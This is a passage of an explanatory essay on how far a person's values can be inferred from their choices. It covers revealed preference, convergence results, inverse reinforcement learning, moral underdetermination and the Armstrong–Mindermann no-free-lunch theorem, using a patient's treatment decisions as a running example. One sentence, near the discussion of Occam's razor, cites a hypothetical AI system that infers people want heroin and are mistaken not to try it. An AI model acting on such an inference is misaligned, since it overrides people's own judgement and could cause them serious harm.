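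Some choices can be predicted from much weaker assumptions. Suppose the tester assumes only that Ana's preferences are transitive and that more of either attribute is better. Ana must then prefer (10, 3) to (6, 5), because (10, 3) is better than (10, 2), which she already prefers to (6, 5). This reasoning settles 192 of the 3,025 trade-offs. The other 2,710 that the weighted formula settled depend on its assumptions that the values of the two attributes add together and that each point has a constant value. The Dutch survey described earlier gives reason to doubt that people value each extra year equally.

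Enlarging the model class can never shrink the identified set, so a tester who wants definite conclusions is tempted to assume a narrow form, even though it may leave out Ana's real profile. The tester can sometimes detect this mistake from her answers. If Ana also said that she preferred (9, 1) to (5, 5), no value of *w* would fit all three answers, and the tester would know that the weighted formula was wrong. But finding a *w* that fits doesn't show that the formula is right, since it fits the two original answers and may still give the wrong plan.

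### Bounds that need no formula

The economist Hal Varian showed in 1982 how to draw conclusions from a person's purchases without choosing a formula for their values. His method starts with choices that obey the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, the consistency rule in Afriat's theorem. For any two mixes of goods, it determines whether the first is better under every well-behaved utility function that fits the choices. "Well-behaved" means, roughly, that more is better and that utility is concave, so it doesn't rise faster as a person gets more. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) uses a similar idea and notes that Varian's version relies on linear programming, a standard way to solve problems made up of linear inequalities.

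The passing answers in the earlier token test show what such bounds look like. Ana chose 6 hours of home help and 3 sessions of physiotherapy in week one, when an hour cost one token and a session two, then 3 hours and 6 sessions when the prices swapped. Now compare some other mixes with her week-one choice:

- Eight hours and 1 session would have cost only 10 of her 12 tokens that week, so this mix is worse than the one she chose. In the terms of *Revealed Price Preference* (2018), her choice is "revealed strictly preferred" to it.
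- Seven hours and 4 sessions is better, because it contains more of both.
- Three hours and 6 sessions could be better or worse. Each of her two choices was too expensive in the week when she made the other, so her purchases never compare them.

Every mix is certainly worse, certainly better, or undecided. Choices from more budgets can shrink the undecided group. But the method gives only an order. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* notes that utility in Varian's setting has no natural units, so the size of the gap between two mixes has no meaning.

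Even these bounds depend partly on an assumption that the choices cannot test. If Ana's utility function is concave, the mix halfway between her two choices, 4.5 hours and 4.5 sessions, must be at least as good for her as whichever of the two she likes less. Without concavity, it could be worse than both. Assuming concavity can therefore narrow the identified set, but no set of purchases from budgets like these could show that concavity is false. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2020) points out this well-known consequence of Afriat's approach.

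### Why asking more questions may not be enough

The assumptions the tester is willing to make determine whether the choice of model class stops mattering once Ana has answered enough questions.

Suppose some plans differ only in independence, on the scale from 0 (constant nursing care) to 10 (full independence), and Ana always prefers more. The tester has asked about thousands of pairs, but never about a plan with independence below 0.2. All her answers fit a profile in which constant nursing care is worth as much as full independence. In this profile, value drops steeply to its lowest point at 0.1, then rises steadily as independence increases to 10. Asking about a plan at 0.05 would rule this profile out, but a similar one with its lowest point at 0.02 would still fit. As long as the tester never asks about 0 itself, some profile of this kind will always fit, and it will be disastrously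 wrong about nursing care.

The same problem can affect every plan at once. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an earlier version of their paper, proves that fitting the answers to more and more questions can lead a tester towards concluding that the person is indifferent between all the options, whatever the person's real preference is. The only condition on the real and fitted preferences is continuity, which rules out sudden jumps.

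Their proof constructs the misleading profiles directly:

1. After *k* questions, divide the range of possible plans into small regions, each less than 1/*k* across, so that no region contains more than one of the plans in the questions.
2. Give each of those plans a score between 0 and 1 that matches Ana's ranking. This guarantees that the profile reproduces all her answers.
3. Elsewhere in every region, let the score rise to 2 at one point and fall to −2 at another, returning to 0 at the edges so that there are no jumps.
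4. Take any two plans, X and Y. Very close to X is a plan that scores 2, and very close to Y is a plan that scores −2. But there is also a plan close to X that scores −2 and one close to Y that scores 2.

As *k* grows, these neighbouring plans get closer and closer to X and Y. Economists usually count two preferences as close if they lead to the same choices between nearly identical options. By that standard, the limit of these profiles must rank each of X and Y at least as high as the other, for every X and Y, so it is indifferent between all plans. Every profile in the sequence still prefers some plans to others, but its rankings vary so sharply between almost identical plans that the overall ranking disappears in the limit.

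This problem remains however many answers Ana gives, as long as the number is finite. If the tester had her ranking of an infinite set of plans that came arbitrarily close to every possible plan, continuity alone would determine the rest of her preference.

### What makes the answers converge

The misleading profiles all sometimes give a lower score to a plan that is better in every respect, which a tester might refuse to accept. Chambers and colleagues show that excluding such profiles solves the problem. They assume that both the person's preference and the fitted profiles are continuous and *strictly monotone*, meaning that more of every attribute is strictly better. The questions must eventually include plans close to every possible plan and compare every pair of the plans they include. Any sequence of profiles that fits the growing set of answers then converges to the person's real preference.

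The proof works because an answer about one pair also settles nearby pairs. Suppose Ana would prefer Plan B, at (6, 7), to Plan A, at (9, 2), but the tester has never asked about them. Because her preference has no jumps, she would also prefer a slightly worse version of B to a slightly better version of A. Sooner or later, the tester asks about such a pair, say (5.9, 6.9) against (9.1, 2.1), and she chooses the first. Every strictly monotone profile that fits this answer must rank B above (5.9, 6.9), (5.9, 6.9) at least as high as (9.1, 2.1), and (9.1, 2.1) above A, so it must rank B above A, as Ana does.

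The argument works even if Ana likes two plans equally and the tester sees only which one she picks. Her pick shows that she finds that plan at least as good as the other, and the small differences between the tested plans and the real ones are enough to turn "at least as good" into "better".

The later version of the paper replaces monotonicity with a more general condition called *local strictness*. Whenever X is at least as good as Y, there must be plans arbitrarily close to them for which the preference is strict. This rules out whole regions of plans among which the person is indifferent. The model class must also be *closed*, meaning that a sequence of profiles in the class cannot converge to one outside it. In the proof, each new answer can only remove profiles from the identified set. Because the class is closed, at least one profile fits all the answers if some profile remains at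 every stage. Two different profiles that fit all the answers would have to rank some pair of tested plans in strictly opposite ways, but Ana's answer about that pair would have removed one of them. So exactly one profile fits all the answers, and Chambers and colleagues show that every sequence of fitting profiles converges to it.

A version of this result doesn't assume that Ana has a stable preference. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with strictly monotone profiles, either the identified set eventually becomes empty as the answers accumulate, or the greatest distance between any two profiles in it shrinks towards zero.

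Convergence may be slow. Chambers and colleagues also consider people who sometimes choose the option they like less. Their method picks the preference that conflicts with the fewest observed choices, and they give a formula for a number of questions sufficient for a given permitted error. For lotteries over three outcomes, if a person's chance of choosing the option they prefer always exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin, halving the permitted error multiplies the formula's leading term by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The formula is an upper bound, so a tester might need far fewer questions, but it gives little assurance that a few hundred are enough.

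Monotonicity is also a claim about what people value, and it can be false. A patient who considers life with constant nursing care worse than death would not want more months of it. If the tester assumes that longer life is always better, the patient's real profile is not in the model class, and asking more questions can't add it. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that some choices have no direction that everyone would call an improvement. Their example is the allocation of distinct objects, such as school places, which people may rank differently.

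Recovering a person's ranking also does not guarantee recovering the numbers behind it. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that utility functions can fit larger and larger sets of choices and still converge to the wrong function, even in theories where each preference has an essentially unique utility function. It also shows that, for many standard theories of choice between uncertain sums of money, an experiment that recovers the person's preference recovers the utility function too. In those choices, an option that pays more in every circumstance is clearly better. Ana's treatment plans don't pay out in money, so a tester would need a similar scale on which everyone agrees what counts as an improvement.

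### When the remaining spread is harmless

The doctors don't need Ana's exact profile. They need to know which plan to choose, and the remaining profiles may all agree on that.

Skalse and Abate (2024) make this idea precise in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning concerned with inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour. It represents these aims as a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step the agent might take. Several reward functions often explain the same behaviour. In Ana's case, value profiles play the role of reward functions. Let *f* be the rule that turns a profile into answers to the battery, and *g* the rule that turns a profile into the decision the doctors want to make. The ambiguity is harmless if any two profiles that produce the same answers under *f*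 also produce the same decision under *g*.

This condition covers every set of answers a patient might give. For Ana, the doctors only need to check the profiles that fit her answers. Under fixed weights, the ambiguity is harmless for the choice between (5, 5) and (9, 1), but not for the one between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4).

The size of the identified set is a poor substitute for this check. Skalse and Abate measure size by *diameter*, the greatest distance between any two members. If distance is the difference in *w*, Ana's set has a diameter of about 0.07. A set running from 0.55 to 0.95 would be more than five times as wide, yet all its members would rank (8, 3) above (4, 6.4), while the members of Ana's set don't all rank them the same way. Skalse and Abate caution that diameter doesn't capture all the structure of the ambiguity.

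Whether the spread matters also depends on what the doctors want to learn from the answers. Behaviour that is always optimal is enough to work out the best course of action, but Skalse and Abate prove that, outside the very simplest cases, it is not always enough to work out how the other courses of action compare. The ten rankings from the start have a similar limit. Suppose Ana also says she prefers B to D. Six rankings remain, all with B first, so the doctors know what to do if B is available. If B becomes unavailable, they can't tell whether she would prefer C or D, because three of the six rankings put C next and three put D next.

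The remaining ambiguity about a person's values is riskier when circumstances change. Skalse and Abate study two standard models of imperfect choice, in which people tend to choose better actions but do not always do so. They find that the ambiguity is harmless if the inferred values are used in the environment where the behaviour took place, because all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank the possible courses of action identically there. This guarantee assumes that the model of choice is correct, and it no longer holds if the chances of different outcomes change.

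Suppose an operation gives Ana a 50% chance of a long life with constant care and a 50% chance of a shorter, independent life. Those outcomes are worth 8 and 2 under one value profile, and 2 and 8 under another. The operation is worth 5 on average under both, so both fit her preference for it over a drug treatment worth 4.5. Then a new technique raises the chance of the longer life to 60%. The operation is now worth 5.6 under the first profile and 4.4 under the second, so it is better than the drug only under the first.

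A much smaller change could have the same effect if the outcomes were further apart in value. Suppose one profile values the longer life at 105 and the other outcome at −95, and a second profile reverses these values. The average is still 5 under both, but raising the chance of the longer life to just 51% makes the operation worth 7 under the first profile and 3 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove a general result of this kind. If only such averages can be inferred from the behaviour, then after any change in the chances, however slight, some of the reward functions that fit are as far apart as the paper's measure allows. To advise on the new technique, the doctors would need Ana's judgement of each outcome separately, because they could infer only the average from her judgement of the operation.

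## Value profiles that give the same verdict in every case

Ana's answers didn't show how she would choose between (8, 3) and (4, 6.4), but asking her would have settled it. Other differences between value profiles would remain unresolved even if the tester knew her verdict on every possible case, including moral choices that have nothing to do with medicine.

Suppose the tester knows all those verdicts. Some of the profiles that fit them differ only in notation, such as the scale of their scores. Others attribute different reasons or beliefs to Ana. Philosophers disagree about whether these differences are any more real than a change of scale.

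### What matters and how it matters

Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, give a precise way to describe how moral views differ in their reasons. They call a view's full list of verdicts its *deontic content*, which specifies which of the available options are permissible in every situation. A *reasons structure* underlies these verdicts. It specifies which properties matter in each situation and includes a weighing relation, which ranks sets of those properties against one another.

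A reasons structure produces a verdict in three steps:

1. List the options open to the person.
2. For each option, keep only the properties that matter in that situation.
3. Compare the resulting sets. An option is permissible if its set ranks at least as high as the set of every other option on the list.

Let N(*x*, *K*) be the set of relevant properties that option *x* has in situation *K*. Option *x* is permissible if N(*x*, *K*) ⊵ N(*y*, *K*) for every available option *y*, where ⊵ means "ranks at least as high as".

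Suppose Ana's daughter asks whether the prognosis is bad. Ana can answer bluntly, causing 8 points of distress, answer gently, causing 6, or lie, causing 3. If distress is the only property that matters, she should lie. If being a lie also matters, and any set of properties that includes being a lie ranks below any set that doesn't, she should answer gently, because that causes less distress than answering bluntly.

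Those two reasons structures lead to different verdicts, but other pairs lead to the same ones. Dietrich and List's example is ethical egoism, the view that each person should pursue their own interests. In one version, the property that matters depends on who is choosing. It is Ana's welfare when Ana chooses and her brother's welfare when he does. In another version, the same property, the chooser's own welfare, matters whoever is choosing. More welfare ranks higher in both versions, so they agree about every choice anyone could face.

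Dietrich and List call this the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. Even a complete list of verdicts does not determine which reasons structure produced it. They compare it to the philosopher W. V. Quine's claim that rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations. They also show that the egoism example is one case of a general result. If a view has a reasons structure in which different properties matter in different situations, it also has one in which the same properties matter everywhere, though the second structure may have to count facts about the situation, such as who is choosing, among those properties.

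### Two reasons never to lie

The following two profiles are harder to read as two wordings of one idea than the two versions of egoism are. Ana will never lie to her daughter, and there are two possible reasons. Under the *duty profile*, she owes her daughter honesty, so she must not lie, whatever the consequences of telling the truth. Under the *outcome profile*, she judges every choice by its outcome, and she counts having lied to her daughter as a worse outcome than any amount of distress.

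Both profiles lead her to give the gentle answer about her prognosis. In other cases, the outcome profile has to be more elaborate to keep matching the duty profile.

| Case | Ana's verdict under the duty profile | What the outcome profile needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| A lie would spare her daughter distress | Don't lie | Her lie is worse than any distress |
| A lie would stop her brother telling her daughter two lies | Don't lie | Her own lie is worse than his two |
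| A lie today would save her from telling three next week | Don't lie | A lie now is worse than several later |

Suppose Ana thinks the same rule applies to her brother, so he must not lie to her daughter even to stop Ana from telling two lies. The outcome profile would then have to rank Ana's one lie as worse than her brother's two, and his one lie as worse than her two. No single ranking of outcomes can do both, so the profile needs a separate one for each person. An outcome in which Ana has lied is especially bad *relative to Ana*, and an outcome in which her brother has lied is especially bad relative to him. This means that each person has a special reason to avoid outcomes that contain their own lies, not that lying harms the liar.

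With these additions, the two profiles agree whenever Ana has an honest option. A tester could watch her refuse to lie in every such case and still not know whether she refused out of loyalty to her daughter or to avoid an outcome she dreaded.

### The general recipe and its limits

Philosophers call this construction *consequentializing*, after consequentialism, the family of moral views that judge acts by the value of their outcomes. The method is to take whatever features of an act a rival view treats as relevant and build them into the act's consequences. Baumann (2025) examines it at length in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, and his chapter *Going Algorithmic* traces it to a 1993 article by the philosopher Jamie Dreier.

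The recipe requires two main changes to ordinary consequentialism. First, it needs a broad notion of consequences. The fact that Ana has lied counts as a consequence of her lying, although the lie did not cause that fact in the way it might cause distrust. Second, it needs the idea of goodness relative to a person, which solved the problem with Ana's brother. The values also need careful adjustment. For example, to copy an absolute ban on murder, a consequentialist has to assign infinite negative value to any outcome that contains a murder. Supporters claim that the recipe can match the verdicts of any remotely plausible moral view.

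Dietrich and List show that this depends on how one describes the options. In an example they borrow from the economist Amartya Sen, a polite guest never takes the biggest slice of cake. The guest may take either the medium or the small slice when a large one is also offered, but must take the small one when only those two are offered. The first verdict requires the medium and small slices to rank equally, and the second requires the small one to rank higher, so no ranking of the slices fits both.

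A consequentialist can avoid this problem by describing the options more fully. Taking the medium slice when it is the biggest available could count as a different outcome from taking it when a bigger one is there. But if every outcome's description includes the whole situation, no outcome appears in more than one situation. A ranking can then reproduce any verdicts by placing the permissible options above the others in each situation. Dietrich and List call such a ranking completely uninformative, because it only restates the list of verdicts.

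Moral dilemmas are another difficulty. If every option open to Ana were a lie, she might think that none of them was permissible. An ordinary ranking would still put at least one option at the top, and the outcome profile would allow any option ranked there. Baumann notes that supporters have proposed several ways to handle dilemmas, but that it is not yet clear whether they can overcome all the technical problems.

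The reverse recipe, *deontologizing*, turns a consequentialist view into one based on duties. The simplest version lists every act that the consequentialist view requires or forbids, then adds a different explanation, for instance that the required acts treat people as ends in themselves. The result may look more like a list of acts than a moral theory. Baumann suggests shortening the list with general duties that can outweigh one another, such as keeping promises and preventing harm.

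### The same problem for beliefs and utilities

Savage's theorem separates a person's beliefs from their values only if each outcome is worth the same to them whatever the facts turn out to be. This assumption is called *state-independent utility*.

Suppose Ana is choosing between support packages that pay different amounts depending on whether the government ends its subsidy for home help. Let *u*₁ be the value of what a package pays if the subsidy ends, and *u*₂ the value if it continues. If Ana thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, the package is worth 0.5*u*₁ + 0.5*u*₂.

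Now suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that the subsidy will end. Suppose also that whatever she receives is worth only two-thirds of *u*₁ to her if the subsidy ends, but twice *u*₂ if it continues. The package is worth 0.75 × ⅔*u*₁ + 0.25 × 2*u*₂, which again equals 0.5*u*₁ + 0.5*u*₂. This holds for every package, so the two profiles rank all packages alike. Any other nonzero probabilities would work too, because a change in the utilities can always cancel a change in the probabilities.

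Assuming state-independent utility excludes the profile whose values shift with the subsidy, but which profile that is depends on what the tester measures. Suppose an hour of home help costs $30 without the subsidy and $10 with it, and Ana's ranking treats a dollar paid in one case the same as a dollar paid in the other. Two profiles fit this ranking. In the *dollar profile*, every dollar is worth the same to her. In the *hours profile*, she wants money only for the help it buys, and every hour of help is worth 20 points.

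| | If the subsidy ends | If the subsidy continues |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an hour of help | $30 | $10 |
| Dollar profile: chance × value of a dollar | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Hours profile: chance × value of a dollar | 0.75 × ⅔ = 0.5 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 |

Each profile has state-independent utility by its own measure. A tester who assumes that a dollar keeps its value will conclude that Ana gives the subsidy a 50% chance of ending, while one who assumes that an hour of help keeps its value will conclude that she gives it a 75% chance. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane make the general point in *State-Dependent Utilities* that the probability in theorems like Savage's is unique only relative to a choice of what counts as a constant outcome, and that there are often several reasonable choices.

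In the earlier example, Ana's refusal of the operation could come from liking Plan B or from distrusting surgeons. The subsidy example shows that even a complete ranking would not have been enough to tell which.

### Whether the difference matters

Dreier thinks that a moral view and its consequentialist copy are the same view in different words, just as 100° Celsius and 212° Fahrenheit are the same temperature. Baumann explains that Dreier's argument depends on what people mean when they call an outcome good. If calling an outcome good only guides choice, then "having lied now would be terrible relative to me" adds nothing to "I must not lie now", and only a moral view's verdicts would matter.

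If every value profile that fits Ana's verdicts favours Plan B, her doctors' uncertainty about her reasons is harmless by Skalse and Abate's test.

The main objection is that a moral view also includes an explanation of why acts are right or wrong. The philosopher Douglas Portmore, who defends consequentializing, argues that two theories with identical verdicts can be distinct for this reason. Baumann gives an example that another philosopher, Schroeder, took from Frances Kamm. Kamm holds that some acts are wrong because people are inviolable, meaning that their status makes it impermissible to treat them in certain ways. Nobody's choices can give people this status or take it away. A consequentialist theory that copies Kamm's verdicts has to assign a bad value to violations instead, which is a different claim from hers. Similarly, if Ana is honest because of what she owes her daughter, a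 very bad score for outcomes that contain her lies does not describe her reason.

Dreier can reply that only the features that affect the verdict matter, however a theory labels them. Baumann answers that explanation has a direction, so even if the right act always has the best outcome and always respects people, it could be right because of one of these features and not the other. He considers this only a tentative case against Dreier.

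*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* also rejects the idea that identical preferences are enough to establish identical beliefs. It examines several kinds of representation, including those with state-dependent utility, that determine the same preferences but are not all psychologically equivalent. Likewise, in the subsidy example, Ana would choose the same packages whether she thought the subsidy would probably end or thought the chances were even, but these are different states of mind.

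Whether this matters to someone who relies on a predictor depends on what they use it for. If they want it to explain Ana's choice, it has to get her reason right. Her daughter may want to know why her mother told her the truth, and "I owed it to you" would mean something different to her than "I couldn't stand to have lied." A predictor with perfect fidelity could choose the right answer for Ana and still give her daughter the wrong reason for it. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, another chapter of Baumann's book, describes a related complaint by the philosopher Emet, who argues that consequentialist copies make people who keep such rules look preoccupied with their own moral cleanliness.

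The difference can also matter when beliefs change. Suppose one package pays $60 if the subsidy ends and another pays $60 if it continues. They tie under both profiles. The money would buy two hours of help without the subsidy and six with it, so under the hours profile each package is worth 1.5 hours on average. Then an adviser adopts an official forecast that gives the subsidy a 60% chance of ending, and combines this figure with Ana's values:

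- Under the dollar profile, the first package is worth $36 on average and the second $24, so the adviser should choose the first.
- Under the hours profile, the first is worth 1.2 hours and the second 2.4, so the adviser should choose the second.

The two profiles would still have given the same verdicts if Ana had only updated her own probabilities on new evidence. Suppose she read a news report that was twice as likely to appear if the subsidy was ending than if it was not. Her probability that it was ending would rise from 50% to 67% under the dollar profile and from 75% to 86% under the hours profile. Under both, the first package would become worth twice as much as the second. The profiles give different verdicts because the adviser replaced Ana's probabilities with someone else's. Doctors do the same whenever they combine a patient's values with their own prognosis.

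Dreier's side could answer that Ana's own choice after hearing the forecast is one more verdict, so a complete list would already include it. But the tester could interpret that choice only by knowing how far she trusted the forecast. Taking the first package would fit the dollar profile if she believed the 60% figure, and would fit the hours profile equally well if the forecast led her to believe the chance was about 82%.

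Reasons matter again when a case has a feature that nobody has described before. Suppose the tester's list records only whether Ana herself lies, and the predictor now writes to her daughter on Ana's behalf and could comfort her with something false. If Ana is honest because her daughter has a claim not to be deceived in her mother's name, the message should be true. If Ana cares only that she herself has never lied to her daughter, a false message might be acceptable, since it would come from the predictor. The two profiles agreed on every case in the list only because the list did not distinguish Ana's own lies from lies told for her.

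Someone could again extend the list, so that the question about the predictor becomes one the tester had not asked. This is a fair answer, but it makes Dreier's position less useful in practice. Nobody can list in advance every feature that might matter, so doctors who meet a new case have to extend Ana's verdicts by working out what lay behind them.

In Baumann's discussion of copied theories, a consequentialist copy takes over every feature that the original view treats as relevant, so the two should still agree when a new situation arises. A deontologized copy is built only from the original's verdicts, so its duties may have the wrong weights for the new situation or may not cover it at all. Someone who knew the original's verdict on that situation could then construct another copy that matched it.

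### How far the problem reaches

If only a few contrived profiles had equivalents, a tester could reasonably ignore them. Baumann therefore asks how widespread the problem is, and distinguishes three claims of increasing strength:

- Some moral theories have a rival with the same verdicts and an incompatible explanation.
- Every remotely plausible moral theory has such a rival.
- The choice between *any* two theories with the same verdicts is underdetermined.

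Baumann (2018), in *Parfit, Convergence, and Underdetermination*, describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that the best versions of three major moral traditions agree about which acts are right. In the consequentialist version, acts are right because they follow from the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them. In the Kantian version, they are right because everyone could rationally will the principles behind them, and in the contractualist version, because nobody could reasonably reject those principles. Parfit took this agreement to show that the traditions were climbing the same mountain from different sides. Baumann replies that they still disagree about *why* acts are right.

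The second claim follows if consequentializing and deontologizing both work, since together they would supply a rival for every plausible theory. Baumann finds no support for the third claim in these projects. Some theories that give the same verdicts might still differ in simplicity or in how believable their assumptions are. For example, consequentialist versions of other theories tend to lose the simplicity of traditional consequentialism, because they have to include everything that matters in the original theory. He concludes that we have to compare such theories case by case.

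Many philosophers find theories built by recipe artificial. Robert Nozick called a similar strategy gimmicky in 1974. The same complaint arises in the philosophy of science about André Kukla's recipe for giving any theory a rival. In the rival theory, the original is true whenever somebody is observing, and the universe follows other laws when nobody is. No observation could distinguish the two theories, but scientists have no reason to take the rival seriously.

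Baumann thinks the moral recipes are more respectable. Their main ideas, such as goodness relative to a person, come from established work by Sen and the philosopher John Broome, and many supporters find the resulting theories attractive in their own right. A more serious objection is that the copies are parasitic. To construct one, a consequentialist has to start with the rival theory's verdicts and choose values that fit them, so the values don't seem to explain the verdicts. Baumann replies that this is a fact about how philosophers found the theory, and that someone could have reached the same values independently. But he accepts that recipes alone are unconvincing and that the case for moral underdetermination needs more detailed examples like Parfit's. Parfit's example depends on arguments that many philosophers reject.

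The charge of artificiality applies only partly to Ana. It is easy to imagine a mother who believes she owes her daughter the truth, or one who could not bear to have lied to her. The artificial part is the adjustments that make the outcome profile give the same verdicts as the duty profile, which are a separate ranking for each person and extra weight on lies told now. A tester could reasonably consider the duty profile more likely because it needs no such adjustments. But simplicity is a better guide to which moral theory to accept than to which one a particular person holds, and Ana's reasons may be more complicated than her verdicts require.

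## Telling values apart from errors of judgement

So far, a value profile has counted as fitting Ana's judgements only if it ranks her options the way she does. But people can mistakenly rank the worse option first. If a tester allows for mistakes, many more profiles fit the same answers, including some under which Ana's answers are bad for her.

Suppose her doctors can offer an operation that would give her 9 points for length of life and 4 for independence. Without it, she would have 5 and 7. The predictor reports, correctly, that her considered judgement is to refuse, and that she would refuse similar operations just as steadily. Two explanations fit:

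- In the *weight explanation*, a point of independence matters twice as much to her as a point of length. Refusing is worth 5 + 2 × 7 = 19 and the operation 9 + 2 × 4 = 17, so she is right to refuse.
- In the *fear explanation*, the two kinds of point matter equally to her, so the operation is worth 13 and refusing only 12. But she watched her aunt spend years in a nursing home, and dread of ending up the same way makes her judge as if independence counted double. She would disown this dread if she recognised its effect.

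Both explanations predict the same answer for every pair of plans, because in both Ana answers as if a plan were worth length + 2 × independence. Her answers are equally coherent either way, and asking her to compare more plans can't show which explanation is right. But whether the operation would serve her values depends on which one is.

### Any answers fit any values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for a machine that observes a person's actions. It models the person as a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function *R* gives each action in each state a number from −1 to 1. The planner *p* turns those rewards into actions, with whatever errors and biases the person has. The person's *policy*, π, specifies what they do in every state. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*)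 = π.

When this is applied to judgements, a "state" is a question and an "action" is an answer. π is Ana's complete list of answers, *R* scores each possible answer by how well it serves her values, and *p* is the process she uses to reach her answers. In the fear explanation, *R* weights length and independence equally, and *p* doubles the weight on independence.

The basic theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function *R*, some planner *p* gives *p*(*R*) = π. The proof takes two lines:

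1. Let *p* be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.
2. Then *p*(*R*) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the consequence is serious. The result assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so no further observation can help. Theorems of this kind are called *no-free-lunch* results because they show that a method of inference can't succeed without some assumption about the problem. Here, the missing assumption is about the planner.

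Three extreme pairs of planner and reward function show how little Ana's answers rule out. The reward function *R*₁ assigns 1 to every answer Ana gives and 0 to every other answer. The *greedy* planner picks the answer with the highest reward, and the *anti-greedy* planner picks the one with the lowest. Ana's answer to one question doesn't affect the next, so a greedy Ana is perfectly rational.

| Planner | Reward function | Value of refusing | Value of the operation | What would serve her values |
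|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: gives π whatever her values are | 0 for everything | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Greedy | *R*₁ | 1 | 0 | Refusing |
| Anti-greedy | −*R*₁ | −1 | 0 | The operation |

All three pairs produce exactly Ana's answers. A consistency battery tests only the answers, so it gives no reason to prefer the greedy pair to the anti-greedy one. Testing the values for coherence wouldn't help either, since reversing a transitive ranking produces another transitive ranking.

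An adviser who assumes nothing about the planner also can't limit the possible damage very much. Let σ be the adviser's policy for choosing on Ana's behalf, and let *V*(σ, *R*) be the value that σ achieves if her reward function is *R*. The *regret* of σ is how far it falls short of the best possible policy:

Reg(σ, *R*) = max *V*(σ′, *R*) − *V*(σ, *R*), where the maximum is over all policies σ′.

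Armstrong and Mindermann quote a bound from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues:

max over *R* of Reg(σ, *R*) ≥ ½ × max over σ′ and *R* of Reg(σ′, *R*).

The bound means that, whatever policy the adviser follows, some possible values make its regret at least half the worst regret any policy could have. Adding the regret of σ under *R* to its regret under −*R* cancels the two terms for σ and leaves the gap between the best and worst policies under *R*, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half that gap. If refusing is worth 1 to Ana and the operation −1, or the other way round, an adviser who picks either option risks losing 2 points. Tossing a coin would lose 1 point on average in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss. The bound treats every reward function as possible, so it measures the regret an adviser risks by assuming nothing about Ana. A doctor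 who knows something about how people reason faces a smaller risk.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

When several explanations fit the evidence, a common rule, known as Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, compares how the rule works for physics and for preferences. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, the choice between them hardly matters in practice. Two explanations of a person's behaviour can also make identical predictions, but an AI system might act very differently depending on which one it used. A comment on the post gives the example of a system that infers that people want heroin and are making a mistake by not trying it.

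Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor doesn't solve this problem. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it, written *K*. Their argument has two steps:

1. Any pair that fits Ana will generate her answers if a program applies the planner to the reward function. That takes only a short extra instruction, so *K*(π) can't be much larger than *K*(*p*, *R*).
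2. A short program can also turn her answers into any of the three extreme pairs. "Always give these answers" describes the indifferent planner, and "1 for each of these answers and 0 for the rest" describes *R*₁.

Together, these steps show that *K*(extreme pair) ≤ *K*(*p*, *R*) + *c* for every pair (*p*, *R*) that fits, where *c* is a small constant. The extreme pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations.

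A similar argument applies to reversed values. For any planner *p*, define −*p* as the planner that flips the sign of the reward function before applying *p*. The pair (−*p*, −*R*) then produces the same answers as (*p*, *R*), and describing it takes only two more minus signs. Even if the weight explanation is a reasonable account of Ana, it is only slightly simpler than saying that she wants a short and dependent life and always chooses against it.

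Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable account of a person is more complex than the extreme pairs, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. A preference for simplicity would therefore count against it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This information can't be found in Ana's answers alone, because people have to decide which parts of her behaviour count as errors.

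This last claim is only a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable account. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the program for the reasonable pair is the character "0" and every other pair needs a very long program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as applying a planner or reversing a sign, add at most *c* to the length of a program. They leave the question of how small *c* must be to intuition.

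In the published reviews of an earlier draft (NeurIPS, 2018), one reviewer objected that the constant had no upper limit and that the draft didn't justify its assumption that reasonable accounts are complex. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the authors explained the assumption. The result about reversed values is more secure, because it requires only a language in which reversing a sign adds little complexity, and it holds however complex Ana's real values are.

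Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves the indifferent pair among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three extreme pairs, but a mixture could still meet this requirement by using the indifferent planner for some questions and the greedy one for the rest.

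### What "considered" assumes

We can rule out fear as the explanation for a considered judgement only if we assume that adequate information and reflection would have removed the planner's fear. Information and reflection would plausibly correct some errors, such as misreading a prognosis or overlooking an option. They are less likely to remove a dread that Ana has carried since her aunt's illness, since thinking about nursing homes for longer might make it stronger.

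Defining what counts as a considered judgement can't separate a person's values from their errors. If the person only needs to have had enough information and time, researchers can check whether a judgement qualifies, but it may still contain errors. If the judgement must be free of error, it reveals the person's values by definition, but researchers would need to know those values before they could tell whether it qualified. Whether reflection would lead Ana to a single stable answer is a separate question.

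So whether Ana's doctors should treat her refusal as an expression of her values depends on a claim about her planner. Her judgements can't establish that claim, even when the predictor has perfect fidelity.

### Adding assumptions about how people err

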